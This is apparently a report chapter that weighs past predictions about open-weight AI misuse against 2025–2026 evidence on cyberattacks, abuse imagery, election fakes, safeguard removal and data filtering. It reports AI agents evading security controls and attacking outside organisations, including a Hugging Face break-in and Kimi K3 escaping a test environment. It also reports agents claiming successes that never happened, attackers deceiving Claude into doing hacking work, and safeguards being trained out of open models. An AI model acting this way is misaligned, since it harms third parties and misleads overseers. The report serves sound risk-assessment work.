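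His forecast about attacks is **untested** because he warned of what might happen without appropriate guardrails, and Anthropic and other companies introduced guardrails before the forecast period ended. He did not predict that anyone would carry out an attack. The absence of attacks may be partly due to those safeguards, or the danger may have been smaller than he thought.

Users can remove or bypass the guardrails on open models, so they matter less unless developers find a way to keep dangerous knowledge out of the models during training. If open models trail closed ones in biology by four to eight months, as they do in general, they will match the closed models of July 2026 between November 2026 and March 2027. Researchers could then test, without any company's permission, whether those open models supply all the missing pieces.

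## Cyberattacks

Predictions about cyberattacks are easier to check than predictions about biological weapons, because cyberattacks happen every day and often leave records. Restriction advocates predicted that open models would become good at breaking into computer systems, that criminals and spies would adopt them, and that mass harm would follow. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, for example, made the second of these predictions in 2023 when they imagined cybercriminals using LLaMA.

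Openness advocates, including the signatories of the July 2026 letter, predicted that defenders would gain at least as much as attackers, because a model that can find a flaw can also help fix it. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. The prediction about defenders doesn't strictly contradict the claim about adoption, since attackers could use open models heavily while defenders gained even more from them.

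### What open models can do

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

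The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally required at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, which a model had to attack from start to finish without help. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open model, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models for this work. The range of four to seven months therefore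 describes only the best open model, and others were further behind.

The open models were also much cheaper to run.

| Model | Estimated cost of one long run on a simulated network |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 |

On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 1/45 as much. These figures use the prices the developers advertise for their own services, so someone running a downloaded copy might pay more or less.

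AISI trusted its results on the networks less than its results on the short tasks, because it had only a few networks. It also couldn't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Most importantly, GLM-5.2 had caught up only with closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had ever measured. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat those advances.

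UK AISI's next test, done jointly with CAISI, gave an early indication. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into a working attack. The last stage is running any code the attacker chooses, which can give them control of the target.

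| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model reached the last stage | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76 percent is the average Shen reported. Closed models had just improved quickly, so even a gap this large doesn't necessarily mean a long lag.

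Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly available closed models had already done this, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. An attacker with a 10 percent chance each time would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if nobody noticed the failures. The simulated network had no defenders. The evaluators had deliberately built a path into it, and the model started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it network access. TechInformed pointed out that we can't tell from this result how reliably K3 could attack real systems.

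The evaluators turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The gap in how much the public versions could help a criminal is therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest.

Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, released GLM-5.3 in August, which came closer to the advances of April. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

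GLM-5.3 was less impressive in longer operations. The security research firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, more than any open model before it. In separate tests that were not identical, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 sometimes relied on code it remembered from training, even when told not to. In one test, where it had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source software, remembered code contributed to about 80 percent of its successful runs. The model might therefore do worse on private software that it has never seen.

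The prediction that open models would become capable of serious cyberattacks has **come true** for small and poorly defended networks. Nobody has publicly shown that an open model can break into a well-defended network without human help.

### Who has used them

Much of the evidence about adoption concerns ARTEX, a program that a Chinese security engineer published in July 2026 for authorised security testing. It has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one or more models, open or closed. ARTEX gives them tools and divides the work among several AI agents. The engineer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies were already in circulation. Because the code was public but can be used with closed models, people can easily mistake a report about ARTEX for one about open weights. In November, for instance, a European Commission spokesman confirmed that attackers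 had used a "publicly available" AI tool against the Commission. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) noted that Politico had identified the tool as ARTEX, but the spokesman did not name a tool or a model.

In October, the security company CrowdStrike published one of the clearest cases involving an open-weight model. A Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, American defence companies and telecoms providers. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reported that ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek.

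CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations' systems. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company later told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, including some where it had only moderate confidence. A CrowdStrike executive said that a hacker at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, and that with ARTEX the number could exceed 1,500. More commands don't necessarily mean more successful break-ins. Check Point, another security company, found that the agents in ARTEX still fail and report successes that never happened.

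CrowdStrike could see much of this campaign because it recovered transcripts of the operator's instructions. The transcripts show that a person chose the targets and intervened at important points. But the group also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify.

It is also unclear whether Vapor Panda downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used the company's own API. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* describes the threat as ARTEX combined with "commercially available LLMs", which could mean either. If the group used the API, DeepSeek could in principle have seen the requests and cut it off, which nobody could have done if the group ran its own copy. An attack through the API would be an argument for better monitoring by DeepSeek, and would be little evidence about the effects of releasing weights.

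In August, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 described several Chinese state-linked groups. It obtained scripts and logs in which hackers used DeepSeek throughout their operations, from studying their targets to writing attack code. TeamT5 said that state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. AI may have caused the increase, but the groups may also have had more staff or new orders. TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model the hackers had used, and in one case it thought the model was "likely" DeepSeek.

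TeamT5 had found no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Hackers preferred DeepSeek because it was cheap, fairly capable and did little to stop them. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI similarly found that Chinese models were the most common on the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

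CrowdStrike found that ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process, during one intrusion. At the rates AISI estimated for a long run, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.5. A state intelligence service can afford either, but for a small gang attacking hundreds of targets, the difference could decide whether the attacks are worth carrying out.

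The hackers' preference for DeepSeek also suggests that the best open model's lag behind the frontier is a poor guide to the tools attackers use. These hackers seem to have done most of their work using cheaper models well behind it and ordinary hacking tools, with a person in charge.

The prediction that attackers would adopt open models is **borne out**, though they adopted DeepSeek's models rather than LLaMA, as the senators had imagined. The senators were worried because nobody could take a released model away from criminals. The evidence doesn't show how often this mattered, because investigators rarely know whether an attacker had his own copy of the model.

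### Attacks with closed models

People have also used closed models to carry out serious attacks. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A person chose the targets, but Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to Telepolis' *Chiny przeszły do ofensywy. Używają w tym celu sztucznej inteligencji*. The attackers had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work.

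The following spring, a Russian-speaking criminal working alone used Google's Gemini to run a network of hijacked computers at a dental clinic. The security company Trend Micro learned this from 200 logs of his sessions, according to The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet* (2026). Gemini suggested improvements 59 times without being asked.

ARTEX users have also used closed models. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike had linked attacks on South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026 to someone who used ARTEX with Claude. These appear to be the attacks in which, according to the FBI, thieves took personal information about some 67,000 people. If so, one of the two main examples in an alert that emphasised Chinese models involved a closed American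 model.

| Attack | Model | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude (closed) | Attacks on about 30 organisations |
| Dental clinic, spring 2026 | Gemini (closed) | Control of eight computers |
| South Korean finance, autumn 2026 | Claude (closed) | Theft of data about some 67,000 people |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Mostly DeepSeek (open-weight), plus one unidentified | Confirmed activity inside nine organisations, possibly about 140 |
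| European Commission, October 2026 | Not disclosed | Several applications offline; leak of some names and email addresses |

As in biology, counting the known cases would make open models look safer than they are, because investigators usually learn about an attacker who runs his own model only if he is careless with his servers or they find traces on the victim's systems.

Some attackers use both open-weight and closed models. Deepwatch, a security company, describes suspected Chinese state hackers who used DeepSeek's V4-Pro to plan their work and Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool, to carry it out. TeamT5 and another Taiwanese firm also found Chinese hackers using Claude Code and ChatGPT. TeamT5's chief analyst said that Western models were "highly sought-after" but took much more effort to misuse. Closed developers' safeguards seem to make attacks harder without reliably preventing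 them.

Criminals can also steal access to closed models. Amazon found a large campaign in which thieves took the digital keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then used them to run agents that searched for more keys. Such users are hard to ban because each request appears to come from a legitimate customer.

In the summer of 2026, closed models attacked outside organisations without any criminal directing them. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. The most serious incident came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up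 incorrectly.

These incidents count against the view that openness is the main danger, because keeping the weights secret did not prevent them. The developers had the most capable models, gave them hacking tasks, and failed to contain them. But OpenAI and Anthropic could stop their agents and investigate what had gone wrong. Kimi K3 also broke out of one of AISI's test environments, although it didn't try to attack other organisations' websites. If copies of an open model behaved this way on thousands of private machines, no company could switch them all off.

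The attacks known so far therefore don't support the claim that openness is the main danger. Attackers used closed models when they could and open ones when these were cheaper or less restrictive. DeepSeek's weak safeguards and low prices would attract hackers even if it had never released its weights. But the release makes the problem harder to fix, because better safeguards on DeepSeek's own service would not change downloaded copies. Some Chinese developers have responded by reducing the hacking capabilities of new models before release.

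### Whether mass harm has followed

The Paypers' *EU Commission confirms AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) lists cyberattacks that affected the Los Angeles transit system in March 2026, American water treatment plants in July and ships bound for the United States in August. In October, hackers disabled refrigerators and freezers in hundreds of French supermarkets.

Investigators have not publicly tied any of these attacks to an open model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Iran had used a Chinese model in the supermarket attacks. He offered no evidence, and Chinese state media denied the claim, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026).

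Figures for AI-assisted attacks in general are also easy to exaggerate. The FBI's alert mentioned more than 2,250 organisations downstream of ConnectWise, a company whose backup service hackers compromised in October. Some accounts said the hackers gained access to all of them, but Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* reports only unauthorised attempts to sign in. The FBI did not say how many organisations attackers had broken into. Google's researchers, quoted in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, said there was no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement.

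The prediction of mass harm from open models is untested. The people who made it rarely gave a date or said how much damage would count. The absence of such harm is slightly more informative than it is in biology, because cyberattacks are common and attackers already use open models. But CrowdStrike counted only about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in most of October, whether the models were open or closed, so such attacks are probably too new to judge. Part of the increase may also come from investigators learning what to look for.

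It is also unclear whether defenders gain as much from open models as attackers do. Defenders do benefit. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in real networks. But defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, and fixing them quickly can cause damage. Experts attributed a halt of several hours to flights across the United States, and outages in banking and Microsoft applications, to hurried attempts to repair newly discovered flaws. If open models match closed ones within four to seven months, defenders will often have to choose between risking such damage and leaving a known flaw open.

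## Sexual abuse imagery and election disinformation

Two of the misuses people warned about in 2023 require no skill in biology or hacking: making fake sexual images, including images of children, and spreading election disinformation. That June, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation* reported that tools for making realistic images and video were advancing rapidly among open-source developers, and that people had already used such technology for government propaganda and nonconsensual sexual images. Fake sexual images have since become a large and well-documented problem. AI-generated election disinformation had much less effect in 2024 than many people had feared.

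### Images of child abuse

The Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a non-profit that works against the sexual exploitation of children, produced *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a paper on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The paper warned that open-source developers had made adult imagery so realistic that content indistinguishable from photographs was "likely to be common in the very near future". People were already using the same models and techniques to produce abuse material. The focus on open models made sense because their users can avoid a company's filters and train the models further on abuse images.

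One popular open model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, may also have learned from images of real abuse. *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that Thiel found more than 1,000 verified abuse images in a dataset that developers had used to train it. He could find them because the dataset was public. Outsiders can't search a closed developer's training data in this way.

The most useful counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed. For its first study of AI, published in October 2023, its analysts examined 11,108 AI-generated images from a single dark web forum and judged 2,562 both illegal and realistic. Its later figures cover everything its analysts assessed. The 2024 and 2025 totals come from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, and the 2026 figure from The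 Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023, one forum | 2,562 | Not counted |
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | About 4,600 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not included |

The half-year figure for 2026 made headlines because it exceeded the total for all of 2025. But 2025 is a low baseline for still images, since the IWF had found about 7,000 in 2024. IWF analysts say offenders seem to have moved from still images to video in 2025, when developers released several open video models. The number of videos rose during that year. The Japan Times (2025) reported 1,286 in the first six months, which leaves more than 2,100 for the last six.

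The totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports to them. They are also not counts of victims, because some people generate large sets of images of the same child, as the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* points out. Analysts never see the images that people make and keep private, and they probably mistake some fakes for photographs. Desmarais's *Infinite violations* (2026) reported that investigators find it increasingly hard to tell the two apart. Kerry Smith, the Internet Watch Foundation's chief executive, writes in its *Harm without limits* (2026) that her experts can often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the event never happened.

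AI-generated material is still a small part of the abuse imagery the IWF handles. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Of these, 491 reports, or about one in 635, contained realistic AI-generated imagery, though a single report can contain many images.

These totals combine images from every kind of model, so they don't show how many came from open ones. But the IWF's other evidence points strongly to open models. Its analysts say the open video models of 2025 immediately became popular with offenders. In December 2025 they found 202 custom models on one dark web forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims. Offenders make many such models with LoRA, the cheap fine-tuning technique that impressed Sernau in 2023. The resulting files are small, easy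 to share and usable offline.

The prediction by Thiel and colleagues is **borne out**. They gave no date beyond "the very near future", but realistic images were circulating within months and realistic videos within about two years.

### Nudify services and Grok

"Nudify" services turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. Many are websites or chatbots that require no technical skill. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, some services can now make a sexual video of anyone who has a photo online.

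The operators of these services rarely disclose which models they use. When San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024, he alleged that they relied on open-source image models. He said people had visited the sites 200 million times in the first half of that year. Users of these sites never handle the model weights, but the operators need a model that will make the images, and an open model lets them set their own rules for what it generates.

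Other people download custom models themselves. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a University of Oxford study, found almost 35,000 downloadable models built to imitate particular people, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. About 96 percent of the models imitated women. Download counts are a poor measure of harm, because some users want harmless pictures of a celebrity and others make thousands of sexual images.

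In the first half of 2026, British children used a service called Report Remove to report 420 sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people. That was reasonable when the main closed image generators refused to make such images. But in the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photos other people had posted. Grok often complied and posted the result as a public reply. xAI has released the weights of some older language models, but its image generator was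 closed.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued over its research, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and included images of people in underwear or bikinis, so its figures aren't comparable with the IWF's counts of illegal material. Even if the estimate is several times too high, users misused a closed model on an enormous scale.

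The scandal shows that keeping weights private is not enough to prevent this harm, because the developer must also choose to refuse such requests. xAI restricted the feature for everyone within about two weeks, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's regulator had begun an investigation. No regulator could get the 202 models on the forum restricted for everyone. Britain has instead made it a crime to adapt a model to produce child abuse imagery or to distribute such a model, but releasing general-purpose weights remains legal.

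### The elections of 2024

Harris had warned in January 2024 that people would use open models to write inflammatory messages to voters. Others made predictions about AI in general. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press in December 2023 that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", but said he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. The following month, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. WLRN's *Midterm elections likely to see increased effects of misinformation, reduced security* (2025) describes earlier fears that AI-written text messages and fake images of candidates would leave voters confused or apathetic.

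Some of the predicted election disinformation did appear. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording used ElevenLabs, a closed service, and said it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

There was much less AI election disinformation in 2024 than Etzioni had expected. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined, with no sign that they had changed the results. It reached a similar conclusion about the American presidential election, but warned that the data were too limited to rule out an effect. It also found other harms, including harassment of candidates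 and confusion about whether genuine recordings were real.

Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers had rated around major elections in the United States, India, Britain and elsewhere. The figure covers only what fact-checkers chose to examine, and the true share was probably higher because they can often identify a fake video but have little chance of recognising that a model wrote a misleading post. Meta also had an interest in showing that its platforms had coped.

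Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined every example in a database compiled by the magazine WIRED for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). In 39 of the 78 they found no intent to deceive. Some candidates had used AI to translate speeches, for example. They estimated that making something similar to the deceptive cases without AI, by hiring an actor or an editor, would usually cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The database contains only what journalists noticed, so it misses small or private campaigns. The analysis applies the idea of marginal risk to AI in general.

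Etzioni's forecast was **not borne out** in 2024. Harris's warning was too vague to grade, but that year's elections provide little support for it.

### The American midterms of 2026

AI was much more visible in the campaign for the November 2026 midterms than in 2024. By early October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026). It called the new figure "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect.

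Many of the best-known fakes came from the campaigns themselves. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a Republican ad in which a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate, recites social media posts that the real Talarico wrote years earlier. The words "AI generated" appear in small type in a corner. Another Republican campaign used a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff saying that he had only ever seen a farm on Instagram.

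In Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*, Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, had predicted more deepfake attacks on candidates. His company profits from concern about deepfakes, but he was right. The article's main forecast, that people would use such fakes to frighten voters away from the polls, is much harder to check. Wesleyan collected its figures before the vote and they cover advertising, so they don't show whether anyone stayed at home or changed their mind.

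Meta's 2024 calculation would also be hard to repeat for American voters. The Straits Times reported that Meta and X have replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users.

All of this is weak evidence about open weights. A national party can buy a closed tool or pay a studio, and it puts its name on its ads. Open models matter most to people whom a closed service would refuse or report, and those people have good reason to stay anonymous.

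### Why the two predictions turned out differently

The difficulty of older methods explains much of the difference. Before image generators, someone who wanted new abuse imagery needed access to a child or the skill to alter existing photos convincingly. AI removed that obstacle. People spreading political falsehoods could already put a false caption on an old photo for free, so AI made their work only slightly easier.

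If cost were the whole explanation, though, political fakes should have become common as soon as convincing video became cheap. The 2026 ads partly fit this. But Wesleyan's figures work out at more than $600,000 per ad, and most of that presumably went on showing the ads rather than making them. Cheaper production makes little difference to a campaign that still has to pay for an audience.

Distribution is probably at least as important as generation. Someone who makes an abuse image has what he wanted once he has the image, and a fake nude can ruin a girl's life at school if thirty classmates see it. A political lie usually has to reach thousands of people in the right places within a few weeks to affect an election. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for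 one candidate. Their documents mainly described networks of accounts and paid influencers, not deepfakes. Grok's users could generate images and share them with an audience in the same product, which helps explain how the images spread so quickly.

Sexual abuse imagery and election disinformation also differ in how well existing sources already met demand. People don't want political lies any less. Daniel Trielli, who studies media at the University of Maryland, told WLRN that disinformation would be much less of a problem if people weren't so ready to believe it. But partisans already had plenty of false stories to share, so AI added to a large supply. Offenders and people who wanted fake nudes of someone they knew had far fewer sources.

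Journalists and opponents expose many political fakes, while abuse imagery often stays hidden. This difference explains less than it seems to, because finding out that a sexual image is fake doesn't undo its harm. The children who contacted Report Remove already believed that the images were fake, and still wanted them gone. Labeling a political fake doesn't necessarily make it harmless either, since strategists thought the 2026 ads were effective even though some were labeled.

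These explanations also suggest that open models would matter more in elections if they could persuade people in private conversations, because a campaign would then no longer need a convincing video or a viral post. Before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for a presidential candidate (*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, 2025). The chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points.

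Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). They found that training a model to persuade helped more than making it larger. This training made a small open-weight Llama model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger closed model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A propagandist could train an open-weight model this way on their own computers, where no company would see it.

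But these experiments measure the effect on people who agree to have a political conversation with a machine and finish it. Most voters won't do this for a campaign, and those who do will also hear from the other side. As an example with invented numbers, if a campaign got 2 percent of voters to have such conversations and changed the vote of one in 25 of them, it would change 0.08 percent of votes. That could decide a very close race but not most elections.

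People may become easier to reach through AI. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters said they planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, The Standard reported. If they ask a well-known assistant such as ChatGPT, the company that runs it will have more influence over what they read than someone with a downloaded model.

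## Whether safeguards would survive release

Advocates of restriction predicted that someone would soon train the refusals out of open models. Harris argued this in January 2024, and Gopal and colleagues had gone further in 2023, expecting even robust safeguards to fail.

Researchers, including some at the UK AI Security Institute, have repeatedly shown that people can undo an open model's safety training (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes sturdier safeguards as promising but hard to make robust. Outside research, people have retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The prediction is **borne out** for models that developers have taught to refuse, and it came true quickly. Within months of Llama 2's release, Gopal and colleagues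 were using a version without refusals.

### What openness advocates reply

One reply, probably correct, is that most people never remove a model's safeguards. Altering the largest open models takes computing power and expertise that few people have. But the number of people who set out to remove safeguards is a poor guide to how many run a model without them. Concordia AI and Z.ai (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data sometimes erodes its safety training.

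Openness advocates correctly point out that people misuse closed models too, as the cases involving Claude, Gemini and Grok show. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models, which can override the models' safeguards. But the developer of a closed model can still correct it after release. In April 2025 outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have replaced the copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

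Both replies are compatible with refusals being easy to remove. A stronger reply is that developers can build safety into a model before release so that later training can't easily undo it. Researchers have begun to test this.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers usually add refusals near the end of training. By then the model has already learned from text that includes material about pathogens, and that knowledge stays in the weights, so an attacker only has to train away the refusals to get access to it. If the developer removes the dangerous material before training begins, an attacker would have to teach the model the subject, which takes good training data as well as computing power.

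O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They worked mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all of it. For the others, a program searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. More than 90 percent of the documents contained fewer than two such terms and were kept without further checks.

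The strictest filter discarded every document the program flagged. A milder version used a small AI classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless, so it discarded about 5 percent of the documents at that stage instead of 9 percent. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with public multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The questions were easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 percent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which a model could not compare the options. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did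 not fall.

The researchers then tried to train the missing biology into the filtered models, using about 300 million tokens of scientific text over 10,000 training steps, each a small update to the weights. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. Even harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, one of those later safeguards, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The Wikipedia retraining had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of those topics.

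This is good evidence that filtering lasts longer than refusals, but 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the text the models were first trained on. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who could do that much could do more. They suspect that finding suitable material would be the bigger obstacle. The scientific text and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But nobody knows how much an attacker would need, and a state weapons programme may already have its own.

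### When the user supplies the information

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use information a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, so the two methods work better together. But none of the defences held when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the relevant text.

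This is a serious weakness because people increasingly connect models to search engines. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the weakness may matter less than it seems, but a model could still help by explaining the paper or combining it with others. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search their field better than beginners do, so a model without knowledge of virology might also search badly. They knew of no test of this in large models.

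Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing facts than for removing attitudes. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, but a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help criminals from almost anything people write. In other studies, filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and some filtered models were easier to manipulate.

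The results for biology may not carry over to the strongest models. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small, had not been trained as chatbots and only answered test questions. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from harmless text. Casper and colleagues report that a version of filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, possibly because of how OpenAI carried it out. Developers rarely publish enough detail about their filters for outsiders to tell.

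### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced that it had tried something similar on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Moonshot was concerned with hacking rather than biology. Earlier that year AISI had warned that the growing cyber capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported. China had just proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

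Moonshot found that material about hacking had got into both the text used midway through the model's training and the tasks used later for trial-and-error learning. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the material from both and kept the model's general programming skills.

On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 percent. If the score is a success rate, the measures doubled the failure rate, but the model still succeeded about four times in five. It also did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. The Indian Express noted that nobody had independently verified the results. The results also don't show how quickly further training would restore the lost skill, which is the most important question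 about an open model.

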